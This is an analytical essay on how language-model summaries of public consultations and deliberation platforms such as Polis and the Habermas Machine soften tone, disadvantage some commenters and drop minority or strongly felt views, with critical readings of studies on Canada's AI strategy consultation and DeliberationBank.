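The second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had three LLMs revise the essays using a human expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The LLMs changed the meaning much more than the students did, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In a grammar edit, an LLM removed "perhaps", which made the claim firmer, and added that the country would be unready only "until we can implement them efficiently", which made the conclusion more favorable to the technology.

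The LLM revisions also contained more emotional language, both positive and negative. This result and the one for tweets can both be true because VADER gives a text one overall score, in which positive and negative words offset each other. An essay with more of both can score closer to neutral than the original. It can also take a less firm position while using more emotional words, which is another reason not to treat those words as a measure of intensity.

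### Models that intensify emotion

Some rewriting makes feelings stronger. When Llama 3.1 rewrote the arguments in *CLEAR*, the average sentiment moved slightly towards neutral, from +13.18% to +11.39%, but many individual texts changed much more. The sentiment of 335 texts became more negative by over 20% of its original value, and that of 211 became more positive by over 20%. An agency that checked only the average would conclude that the model had barely changed the tone, although hundreds of authors would have found their own texts noticeably more positive or negative.

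How a language model changes tone depends on both the task and the model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models continue or answer posts about climate change from Twitter and Reddit. Overall, the models weakened negative emotions and wrote with less emotional intensity than people did. But *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), another version of the same study, reports that Gemma, a Google model, turned most emotions into anger when it continued a post. Continuing a post means inventing what comes next, which a summariser should never do, so this result is weak evidence of how Gemma would summarise a docket. It is still evidence against the idea that every LLM tends towards a calm tone whatever its task.

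Exaggeration would mislead an official as much as softening would. If a model turned Dale's "a bit noisy" into "intolerable", the regulator might spend time looking for a hardship that didn't exist, and Ruth's letter would stand out less. The evidence on rephrasing and summarising suggests that models mainly soften tone, especially anger. The main exception is the browser study, in which rewriting added fear.

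### Street vendors and financial analysts

A summariser could also soften some people's comments more than others'. Kim and colleagues tested for this with 102 real comments on an Interior Department proposal about environmental reviews and 80 on the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of greenhouse gas standards. They removed everything that identified the author, then added an invented introduction and signature with a name and an occupation. The name suggested a gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups, and the occupation was either financial analyst or street vendor. They made 32 versions of each comment by pairing 16 names with the two occupations, plus one version with no identity.

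Eight LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta summarised every version, with the prompt "Summarize this public comment". They produced over 106,000 summaries, including summaries of versions with added spelling and grammar mistakes. Because the comment stayed the same, any consistent difference between the street vendor's summaries and the financial analyst's had to come from the change of occupation.

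| Measure | Street vendor compared with financial analyst | Average across summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original comment | −0.010 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | +0.028 | −0.25 |
| Length as a share of the original | −0.003 | 0.55 |
| Reading level in US school grades | −0.7 | 18.3 |

All four differences were statistically significant but small. The loss of similarity (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.011) is about 1% of the average. A Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, favoured no effect on length.

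Nearly all the sentiment scores were close to −1 or +1, so a shift of 0.028 is roughly what would happen if 14 in every 1,000 summaries flipped from negative to positive. Most of these comments opposed the proposals, so a more positive tone would usually understate the opposition. But sentiment was the least reliable of the four measures, and unlike the differences in similarity and reading level, the shift did not consistently reappear when the researchers changed the prompt.

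Some of the gap may come from the names of the occupations. Kim and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three. If a 50-word summary mentions the occupation once, replacing the first with the second lowers the grade by 11.8 × 3/50, or about 0.7, which is the entire measured difference. In a 100-word summary, the drop would be about 0.35. "Street vendor" could also make a summary less similar to a comment about greenhouse gases than "financial analyst" would. The occupation effect was the same for every name, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because every name was paired with the same two occupations. Scoring the summaries again with the occupations deleted would show how much of the gap remains.

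Vocabulary can't explain the extreme cases. One model summarised an unsigned comment to the Environmental Protection Agency in detail, but reduced the same text to "No further substantive feedback was provided" when it came from a street vendor. Most of the differences the researchers inspected were minor rewording. An average loss of 1% would matter little if every street vendor lost 1%, but it is more serious if most lose nothing and a few lose their whole argument, because an official who reads only the summary wouldn't know there was an argument to look up.

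Race had no consistent effect. Summaries of comments with Asian names were on average 0.034 more positive than those with White names, a slightly larger shift than occupation produced. But the race effects depended heavily on which names the researchers used, did not reappear with other prompts and failed the Bayesian test. The study used only four names per group, so it could have missed a real pattern. Gender made no detectable difference on any measure.

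Adding spelling and grammar mistakes, about two per 100 words, had negligible effects on the summaries. Comments with clearer reasoning, better organisation and richer vocabulary received summaries closer to the original, though this finding was correlational. The gap between the occupations also seemed wider for weakly written comments. Kim and colleagues describe that result as exploratory, but if it holds, a street vendor who struggles with formal English would be disadvantaged by both occupation and writing.

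Every model preserved less of the street vendor's comment. The gap ranged from roughly 0.9% for Google's models to 1.3% for Anthropic's, and federal procurement checks do not currently measure it. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the results may not apply to the systems agencies would buy today.

The study tested for equal treatment by comparing summaries with one another. It did not measure whether they were milder than the comments, so it provides little evidence about whether LLMs soften comments in general. A sentiment score that is nearly always close to −1 or +1 would also give much the same result for Dale and Ruth. Even if Ruth's letter had been long enough for the sample, it would have lost some of its force before any model read it, because the researchers removed or reworded references to family roles, such as "my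 son", to keep the commenters anonymous.

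## Which views drop out of summaries

To find whose opinions are missing from a consultation's published summary, researchers need to compare it with all the comments behind it, because comparing summaries with one another, as Kim and colleagues did, can't show this. Canada's government released both its summary and the comments in February 2026, after consulting the public about its national AI strategy.

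### Canada's consultation

The consultation ran through October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent over 64,600 answers to 26 questions on eight subjects, including education, infrastructure and public trust. A panel of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports.

In *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), explains how it processed the answers. Survey software analysed keywords, topics and sentiment. Language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then sorted the answers into themes and subthemes, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. Outside researchers suggested using the experts' reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". In the published report, staff paraphrased some of the models' text and copied some directly.

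The ministry did look for minority views. It reports that the process put at least 90% of answers in the right category, so up to about 6,500 could be in the wrong one. Random errors would hardly change the themes, but unusual answers are probably harder to categorise, in which case the errors would fall mostly on views that few people held.

The report covers education and skills in six sentences, and safe AI and public trust in another six. The education summary begins with respondents' "clear view" that Canada needs digital literacy for everyone and advanced AI skills for specialists. The trust summary ends with many people's "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demands for strict regulation, so at least some strong feeling remained in the summaries.

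Neither summary shows how many people held each view, and the minister's office did not explain how the ministry had weighted the responses. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit tried to estimate the split by counting keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. These counts are only a rough guide to opinion, because people on either side may use a word like "ethical". One of the official questions asked how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded", so an enthusiast who repeated the phrase would have added to the count for harms.

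### How close each response came to the summary

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared the two summaries with 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. Each response contained everything one person had written on the subject, up to three answers. Mahajan left out a few near-duplicates and any responses that were off topic, shorter than five words or in French, so the audit can't show whether the summaries lost more of what French speakers wrote. *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy* (Canadian Press, 2025) reports that the government used AI to translate comments as well as summarise them, so some of the French responses may have gone through an extra step.

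Mahajan turned every response and every summary sentence into an embedding. The coverage of a response is its cosine similarity to the closest sentence in the summary:

*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of person *i*'s response and *s*ⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence *j*. Suppose a summary of the airport docket has one sentence on noise, one on trade and one on tower staffing, and their similarities to Ruth's letter are 0.48, 0.12 and 0.15. Her coverage is 0.48, and the other two sentences don't affect it.

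A coverage score means little without a baseline. To get one, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage, repeating this 2,000 times.

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Official summary compared with random | −9.1% | −8.0% |

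Mahajan concludes that six randomly chosen responses would have represented the public better than the official summaries did. But the comparison favours the random responses in two ways.

Differences in style could also affect the scores. Members of the public often write informally and in the first person, while the ministry writes sentences such as "Public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to these opportunities." Two people who disagree about AI could therefore score as closer to each other than to a ministry sentence that accurately describes one of their views. Mahajan's methods include a check that rewrites the official summary to remove differences of style and scores it again, but the results cover the other baselines and omit this one.

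The random "summaries" also have an advantage in length. Each consists of six whole responses, which may each answer three questions, so it can easily contain more ideas than an official summary of only six sentences. A fairer baseline would take one sentence from each of six random responses and rewrite all six in the ministry's style.

The gap is also less certain than Mahajan reports. Average coverage varied between random draws with a standard deviation of 0.024 for education and 0.022 for trust, so each official summary was about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the draws follow a bell curve, nearly 2% of them would have lower coverage than the official summary, but Mahajan gives a probability below 0.1%.

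Mahajan also used the Wasserstein distance, which compares all the responses with the whole summary. Software finds the shortest way to move the responses' points onto the summary's six points, with a sixth of the responses going to each. A lower figure means a closer match. The trust summary scored 0.684, while random draws averaged 0.665, with a standard deviation of 0.024. The difference is less than one standard deviation, so roughly one random draw in five would score worse than the ministry's summary. A summary also scores worse if it gives a sentence to a view that far fewer than a sixth of people hold, which an official who wanted to protect minority views would do.

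### Who had the lowest coverage

Mahajan counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. By that rule, the summaries excluded 16.9% of respondents on education and 15.3% on trust. Both rates are close to 16%, which is about the share of values that far below the average in any bell-shaped distribution. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the cutoff would also rise by 0.2, and the same people would still count as excluded. The overall rates are therefore almost useless for judging how many people the ministry overlooked.

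Differences between groups are more informative. Software sorted the responses into clusters with similar embeddings, nine for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini then named each cluster after reading its ten most typical responses. These are the clusters at the two extremes:

| Subject | Cluster | People | Average coverage | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 0.325 | 78.6% |
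| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 0.401 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 0.422 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.576 | 0.7% |
| Education | AI integration in education | 357 | 0.573 | 0.3% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.705 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 0.309 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 0.414 | 50.2% |
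| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 0.447 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Trust through education and regulation | 584 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.648 | 0.0% |

On both subjects, the cluster with the lowest coverage was highly critical. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models and the same clusters were at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't depend on one company's software. Mahajan calls the pattern "unambiguous" and describes the summaries as manufacturing consensus.

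The table only partly fits that pattern. The education summary covered nearly everyone in the cluster that was sceptical of AI in education, but missed a third of those who wrote about holistic education and community. On trust, half the people in a cluster about transparency and regulation count as excluded, though the summary's opening sentence is about transparency. Mahajan's figures also imply that the trust summary covered another sceptical cluster well. The clusters in the table account for about 412 of the 422 people excluded on trust, which leaves about ten for the two remaining clusters. One of those clusters contains 415 people who doubted that AI can be trustworthy, so at most about 2.4% of them were excluded.

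Opposition to AI therefore can't be the whole explanation. The summaries may have covered critical comments that answered the ministry's questions but not those that rejected the questions. The ministry asked how Canada could improve AI literacy and how it could build public trust in AI. A teacher who worries that pupils will rely on AI too much can answer the first question, and the education summary does mention "cognitive dependency". But people in the worst-covered education cluster questioned whether schools should use AI at all, and wrote about the exploitation of data, corporate control of educational technology and the loss of traditional teaching. Similarly, someone who thinks the public is right to distrust technology companies has no answer to the question of how to build trust. This explanation fits the clusters, but nobody has tested it.

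Low scores were also bound to concentrate in some clusters, because six sentences can't be close to everything that 2,500 people wrote, and Mahajan used the same embeddings to form the clusters and to measure coverage. The audit's contribution is to identify which clusters scored lowest.

The ministry's report gave critics more space elsewhere. A section on overall considerations describes people as "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks", and the passage on investment notes that "skepticism runs deep". Mahajan compared each response only with the six sentences on its subject. A minister who read the whole report would learn that many people opposed AI, but an education official who read only the education paragraph might not.

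### Short, unusual and assertive responses

Mahajan also estimated how the way people wrote affected their coverage, after adjusting for other measured features of the text.

| Type of response | Change in coverage, education | Change in coverage, trust |
|---|---|---|
| Among the shortest fifth | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Unusual for its cluster | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| More assertive than most | +0.023 | +0.025 |
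| More hedged than most | +0.003 | +0.014 |

People who write briefly, as Ruth does, are at a small disadvantage, but it is too small to explain the worst results. The cluster critical of educational technology averaged 0.189 below the overall mean, and brevity would account for only about a fifth of that gap even if everyone in the cluster had written briefly.

The result for assertive responses is weak evidence that strong feeling helps a view survive, because the measure has little to do with feeling. (Mahajan's discussion lists assertive language among the causes of exclusion, but the estimates show the opposite.) Software looked for commands, demands and words such as "must", "essential" and "critical". "Canada must adopt a certification standard" would count as assertive even if its author hardly cared, while "We would have to move" contains none of the listed words. One sentence of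 the education summary is about critical thinking, so anyone who praised critical thinking would have seemed more assertive and also come closer to the summary. This can't account for the similar result on trust, where policy language is a likelier reason, since officials and assertive respondents both write about what Canada must do.

Of the 2,392 people who answered on both subjects, 154 were excluded on both. If the two exclusions were unrelated, the expected number would be about 54. Mahajan infers that some people write in a way that AI summaries overlook whatever the topic. That may be true, but the overlap could also come from people's opinions, which carry over between subjects just as writing style does. Someone who rejects AI in schools, for example, is likely to distrust it elsewhere.

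### Missing views and weakened views

A view is missing from a summary if readers can't tell that anyone holds it. It is weakened if they learn of it but underestimate how much its holders care or how far they would go. The flower importer's view is missing from a summary that mentions only noise. Ruth's view is weakened if the summary reduces her letter to "a health concern".

In the earlier example of 70 mild supporters and 30 strong opponents, softening the opposition to "some concerns" raised the average from −0.5 to +0.4. Omitting the opponents altogether would raise it to +1 and make support look unanimous. An official could detect the omission, but not the softening, by checking the summary against a tally of stances.

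Coverage is better suited to finding missing views than weakened ones. "A resident has mild concerns about night flights and her son's epilepsy" would probably score well against Ruth's letter because it shares her subject. The word "mild" misrepresents her but may hardly change the embedding. Mahajan discusses a related difficulty, in which a summariser turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The rewording might have only moderate coverage, but Mahajan doesn't consider this exclusion, because the summary still contains the idea in a more general form. That is a fair judgement, but the view is still weakened, because the commenter predicted the end of a profession and the official would read about a concern.

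Mahajan separately tested what happened to the content of the responses. One test compared key phrases, using software to extract 30 from each summary and about 2,270 from the responses on each subject. Most of the summaries' phrases had a match in the responses (76.7% for education and 83.3% for trust), but few of the responses' phrases had a match in the summaries (13.2% and 18.2%). Any honest short summary would produce this imbalance, although Mahajan calls it "inconsistent with good-faith compression". A writer who used only the respondents' phrases would score 100% on the first measure and still have to leave out most of the 2,270.

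A more useful test checks whether the summary softened the views it kept. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini compared 20 concepts that appeared in both the responses and the summary. On education, it classified 15 as unchanged in meaning and strength and five as weaker. On trust, it classified 15 as unchanged, four as weaker and one as more general. The weakened concepts mostly concerned urgency, opposition or risk.

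In another test, the model compared each of the education summary's six sentences with the ten responses closest to it. It judged four sentences to be more neutral than those responses, one to match them, and one to reverse them. In the sentence judged to be a reversal, respondents emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training". In the closest responses, they wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training focused on AI. Both versions put critical thinking first, so the summary seems to weaken the demand rather than reverse it.

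For trust, the model's judgements about neutrality varied too much between runs, so Mahajan left them out of the main analysis. The evidence of softening therefore comes from 40 concepts and six sentences. Mahajan checked reliability by running the model five times and measuring how often its judgements matched, which doesn't show whether people would agree with them. There is some reason to doubt they would. GPT-4o-mini classed the trust summary's sentence about strong scepticism as "inferred", meaning respondents had not directly stated it. Yet more than 900 of the 2,757 respondents were in clusters that the same model had named for scepticism, distrust or rejection.

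The softening is still plausible, because other researchers found a shift in the same direction when language models rephrased tweets and summarised news. Human readers could settle the question with little effort by rating the strength of each of the 40 concepts in the responses and in the summaries, without knowing which texts were summaries.

### Whether AI caused the losses in Canada

Mahajan attributes the poor coverage to "a structural property of neural summarization". The audit can't establish that, because staff reviewed the models' work and drafted the report, and nobody summarized the same responses without AI. A civil servant who had to fit 2,500 people's opinions into six sentences would also leave out most of them. To separate the causes, researchers could ask staff to write six sentences without AI, have the models write six without staff, and score both the same way as the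 published version.

Some evidence suggests that the instructions affect which views drop out. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) examined how the ministry summarised the 32 expert reports, which went through the same process as the public's answers. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian companies. The ministry's summary presented trust as a settled goal and largely left out this dispute. Several experts also blamed slow procurement and funding decisions for holding the country back, but Geist found no such urgency in the summary.

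Geist uploaded the same reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. Comparing those summaries with ISED's helped show that the ministry's version had softened disagreement. ISED said it used its models to "identify common themes". A model prompted to find common themes will tend to miss disagreements, so a different prompt might have preserved much of the disagreement. Geist's comparison is informal, and neither AI summary is a neutral standard, but it suggests that using a language model does not inevitably produce false consensus.

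People also soften summaries for their own reasons. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa notes that officials have always been able to put a favourable slant on what they hear. She adds that describing a technical process can make the result look more objective than it is. Scassa traced the public's calls for regulation through the ministry's report. The sections on individual subjects mention "meaningful regulation", strict rules and penalties. The conclusion instead emphasises "regulatory clarity" and describes a "general consensus" in favour of certification, audits and AI literacy, which Scassa regards as soft law and self-regulation. The conclusion still includes one firm demand, for strict liability laws, in a passage on security.

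Each shorter version expressed the public's views a little less strongly. The web page that introduces the report, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, reduces the trust section to three bullet points, which mention strong oversight and enforcement but not the public's strong scepticism. In the final policy, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister acknowledges real concerns about AI and then describes the government's plan as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". A person who had asked the government to keep AI out of schools would not recognise their request in that description. The same document reports that 36% of Canadians consider AI harmful to society and 34% consider it good, so ISED knew how divided the public was.

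Some opinions were never submitted. Civil society groups objected to the short deadline and the choice of experts, boycotted the consultation and set up their own. An audit that compares a summary with the submissions can't detect the missing views of people who refused to take part. Scassa notes that the ministry's report doesn't mention the controversy, though the boycott was a sign of strong feeling.

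The ministry deserves credit for publishing the responses and describing its methods. Mahajan, Geist and BetaKit could not have done their work otherwise. Other governments may have lost just as many views without anyone being able to check.

### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

An experiment in which no staff edited the summaries gives better evidence of what language models do by themselves. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. The researchers recruited a separate group of 300 people for each question.

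Eighteen language models summarised the opinions in batches of 10 to 300. The researchers had trained an evaluator on ratings from 3,600 other people, and it compared each summary with every opinion in the batch. It scored the summary from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how well it represented the person's opinion, how informative it was, how neutral, and how suitable for policymakers.

GPT-5-Mini had the highest overall average, at 0.622, followed by GPT-5 (0.617), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.615) and Claude Opus 4 (0.614). The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550. All of these models are now old. The ranking also doesn't show which model best preserves strong feeling, because neutrality makes up a quarter of the overall score, so a model could gain points for a balanced tone while understating how strongly people felt.

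Scores rose as the batches grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. Models generally did better on topics where opinions were concentrated, such as tipping, than on topics where they were scattered, such as internet influencers. A docket in which nearly everyone makes the same few points is therefore easier to summarise well than one with many unusual reasons.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed the person's life. They identified minorities in two ways.

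The researchers first asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes. Separately, they used embeddings to find outliers, meaning opinions far from their neighbours. Software compared how crowded the space was around each opinion and around its 20 nearest opinions. On tariffs, it did this separately for positive, negative and neutral opinions and picked the most isolated tenth of each, 108 in all. These people held ordinary positions for unusual reasons. The AI question had no sides, so the software looked for outliers within eight topics.

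The table shows how much lower each group scored than everyone else on representativeness, which is how well the summary captured a person's opinion.

| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Outliers | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Randomly chosen people | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The researchers compressed a range of eight rating points into a scale from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.08 equals 0.64 points on the original five-point rating scale, which a reader would notice. The gaps for outliers equal about a quarter to a third of a point. The random groups were the same size as the groups of outliers, so group size can't explain those gaps.

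The researchers looked for outliers among the original 300 opinions on each of the ten questions. Outliers scored about 0.036 lower on average, and the gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models. An agency would have gained little by switching between these models, though newer ones might do better.

### Who counted as a minority

The two methods identified mostly different people. Of the people identified by at least one method, both methods identified only 9.0% on tariffs and 9.6% on AI.

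Some people who thought they were in a minority held common opinions. One wrote that they were unsure whether tariffs would help or harm and wanted more data, as many others did. The researchers suggest that people in this group often felt isolated and expressed themselves with less confidence, which made their opinions easier to overlook. The outliers often didn't realise how unusual they were. One argued that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha.

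An unusual opinion isn't necessarily important. Leaving out the kombucha would harm nobody, and an official might reasonably give the space to a more common use of AI. Neither method measured how much people cared, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to the views of minorities who feel strongly. Ruth could belong to either group or neither. Her medical reason is rare, but she may assume most of her neighbours also oppose the flights.

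A gap in representativeness isn't always a fault. If 900 people fear higher prices and 100 hope for new factories, an accurate summary will devote more words to prices, and the people who wrote about prices will probably find it closer to their own opinion than the others will. Leaving out the factories would be the most serious failure. An average gap of 0.04 could mean that every outlier's view was slightly less prominent, or that most were adequately represented and a few were omitted.

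The evaluator could also have produced some of the gap. It was trained on ordinary people's ratings, and its scores match human judgements only moderately well. It might consistently give low scores to unusual or hesitant opinions, however well a summary describes them. Comparisons with random groups can't reveal that bias, because those groups contain the usual mix of opinions. The researchers could check for it by writing summaries that accurately include the minority opinions and seeing whether the scores rise to the level of everyone else's.

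The order of the opinions seems not to matter. When the researchers tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, they found no consistent advantage for any position. However, they had reported in an earlier abstract that models were sensitive to order, and the introduction to the later version still lists order bias among the findings. If the test result holds for public comments, Ruth's letter is no more likely to be left out of a summary because it arrived near the end of the file.

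A summary can score low for representativeness because it omits a view or because it weakens one. A mother who wrote about her son's epilepsy might give the same poor rating to a summary that left it out and to one that called it a "potential health concern". The regulator would learn that she felt badly represented, but not whether the summary needed a missing fact or stronger wording.

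## How online deliberation tools handle strength of feeling

On a docket, Dale never finds out what Ruth wrote. An online deliberation platform could show him her comment and ask whether he agrees, which would give the organiser information that separate letters don't contain. Whether that information includes how much either of them cares depends on what people can enter, how the software combines their responses, and what the reader finally receives.

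| Approach | What people enter | How the software combines it | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Short statements, and votes on other people's statements | It groups people who vote alike and scores agreement across the groups | A map of the groups, with the statements that unite and divide them |
| Habermas Machine | A paragraph of opinion, then a critique of a draft | It predicts how each person would rank many drafts and holds an election between them | One statement for the whole group |
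| Generative social choice | Written opinions | It picks a fixed number of statements that each stand for an equal share of people | A short list of statements |

### Votes and opinion groups in Polis

Polis is open-source software that activists, researchers and governments have used since the 2010s. In 2015, civic technologists in Taiwan used it for a national conversation about how to regulate Uber. Participants write short statements, ideally with one idea each, and vote on other people's statements one at a time by choosing agree, disagree or pass (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

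The software puts the votes into a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it. It then finds the two directions along which people's votes differ most, uses them to plot everyone on a map, and divides people into two to five opinion groups.

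For each group *g* and statement *c*, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree:

*P*(*g*, *c*) = (1 + members who agreed) / (2 + members who voted)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half before anyone has voted. The statement's group-informed consensus is the product of all the groups' estimates, and Participedia's *Polis* (2023) calls it the platform's core metric.

Suppose the airport conversation has one group of 78 people who mostly want night flights and another of 18 who mostly don't, and everyone votes on two statements.

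| Statement | Agree in group of 78 | Agree in group of 18 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let cargo planes land all night." | 71 | 1 | 75% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| "Only quieter aircraft should land at night." | 55 | 13 | 71% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

A simple count ranks the first statement higher. Group-informed consensus ranks the second far higher, because low agreement in either group lowers the product. The 18 opponents have as much influence on the score as the 78 supporters. But this protects only groups, and Polis forms at most five, so ten people like Ruth would probably be placed in a larger group of opponents.

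### What an agree vote leaves out

An agree vote, like a tick recording that a comment mentions a theme, doesn't show how strongly someone feels unless the platform asks. In 2021, Small and colleagues listed as future work an option for participants to mark a statement as important to them.

A person's distance from the centre of the map depends on how consistently they vote with one side, so it can mislead readers who take it as a measure of passion. Someone who mildly agrees with every statement in favour of the flights can land at the edge, while Ruth, who cares intensely about one statement and passes on the others, may stay near the middle. If she votes on fewer than seven statements, the software drops her from the analysis.

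Participants can still express strength of feeling through the statements themselves. Someone who agrees with "I would have to move if the flights began" is reporting what they stand to lose, and the regulator would need to know how many people agree. But this only works if someone writes such a statement, the moderators keep it and enough people see it.

Moderation could remove statements that express strong feeling. In the Uber conversation, about 100 people submitted nearly 200 statements, and 98 remained after moderators took out those that were unclear or irrelevant, or that repeated a sentiment already present. A moderator could easily decide that "I would have to move" repeats "the noise would be bad for residents".

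The software also shows some statements more often than others. It gives each one a priority score, which is the square of a product of four factors:

- the estimated share of voters who agree with it
- the share who don't pass on it
- how far it separates people on the map
- how new it is

Suppose 70% of voters agree with the statement about quieter aircraft and 10% agree that they would have to move. If the other factors are equal, the first statement's priority is 49 times as high, since (0.7/0.1)² = 49. A statement that divides people regains some priority through the third factor, and every new statement gets an early boost. The formula still tends to give less exposure to statements about hardships that few people share.

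### Language-model summaries of Polis conversations

The original Polis analysis did not process language, so it could not soften anyone's wording. Readers saw the participants' own statements beside the percentages who agreed, disagreed and passed. Summaries written by a language model make a long conversation easier to digest, but they present the participants' views in new wording.

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of using Anthropic's Claude to summarize online deliberation. Models at the time could process only a limited amount of text at once. That limit matters much less now, but DeliberationBank's results on minority opinions suggest that a model that can process every opinion may still represent the unusual ones less well.

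Jigsaw, a unit of Google, later released Sensemaker, open-source software in which a language model sorts participants' statements by topic and summarises them together with the votes. In 2025, organisers in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to analyse a Polis conversation about the area's future. With the votes, the model can report how widely people agree without inferring it from the wording, but not how strongly they feel, because participants can still only vote agree, disagree or pass. If the model also rewords "I would have to move" as "concerns about housing", the reader loses the one sign of strong feeling that the votes could have confirmed.

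### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write one statement that a whole group can endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, typically in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round had seven steps:

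1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, and turns the predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that go to the group. The rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
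5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The models produce revised drafts using the critiques, the participants rank them, and everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words, compared with 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

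The critiques also helped. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check that people weren't just favouring whatever came last, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

Groups became less divided after using the machine. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. But this measure of division counts people as agreeing or disagreeing "to any extent", so it detects when someone switches sides but not when they move from desperate to mild opposition. In a citizens' assembly that used the machine, with 200 people representative of the UK population, opinion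 shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions but did not move on Brexit, where feelings run deep.

### How rankings discard intensity

The second model first predicts how much each person would agree with each draft. Converting those predictions to rankings keeps the order of the drafts but discards how much more a person agrees with one than another. The participants' own rankings also leave this out. For example, suppose three supporters of the night flights deliberate with Ruth and the bus driver, and rate two drafts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

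| Draft | Each of the three supporters | Ruth and the driver, each | People who rank it first | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Allow the flights, with a noise limit." | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4.0 |
| B: "Let planes land until 1 a.m., then close." | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5.4 |

Draft A wins by three to two, although two people strongly disagree with it and all five at least somewhat agree with B. The rankings can't distinguish the supporters' slight preference for A from Ruth's horror of it. In practice the machine generates many more drafts, one of which might beat both. Ruth and the driver could also object to A in their critiques.

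Participants in the experiment rated how strongly they endorsed each draft. The researchers used those ratings to evaluate the system, but the system used rankings to choose the winning draft. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains why. A 2022 version of the system combined predicted scores, using rules that ranged from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Such rules have the same two problems as adding up commenters' feelings on a docket: strength of feeling is hard to compare between people, and people can exaggerate it.

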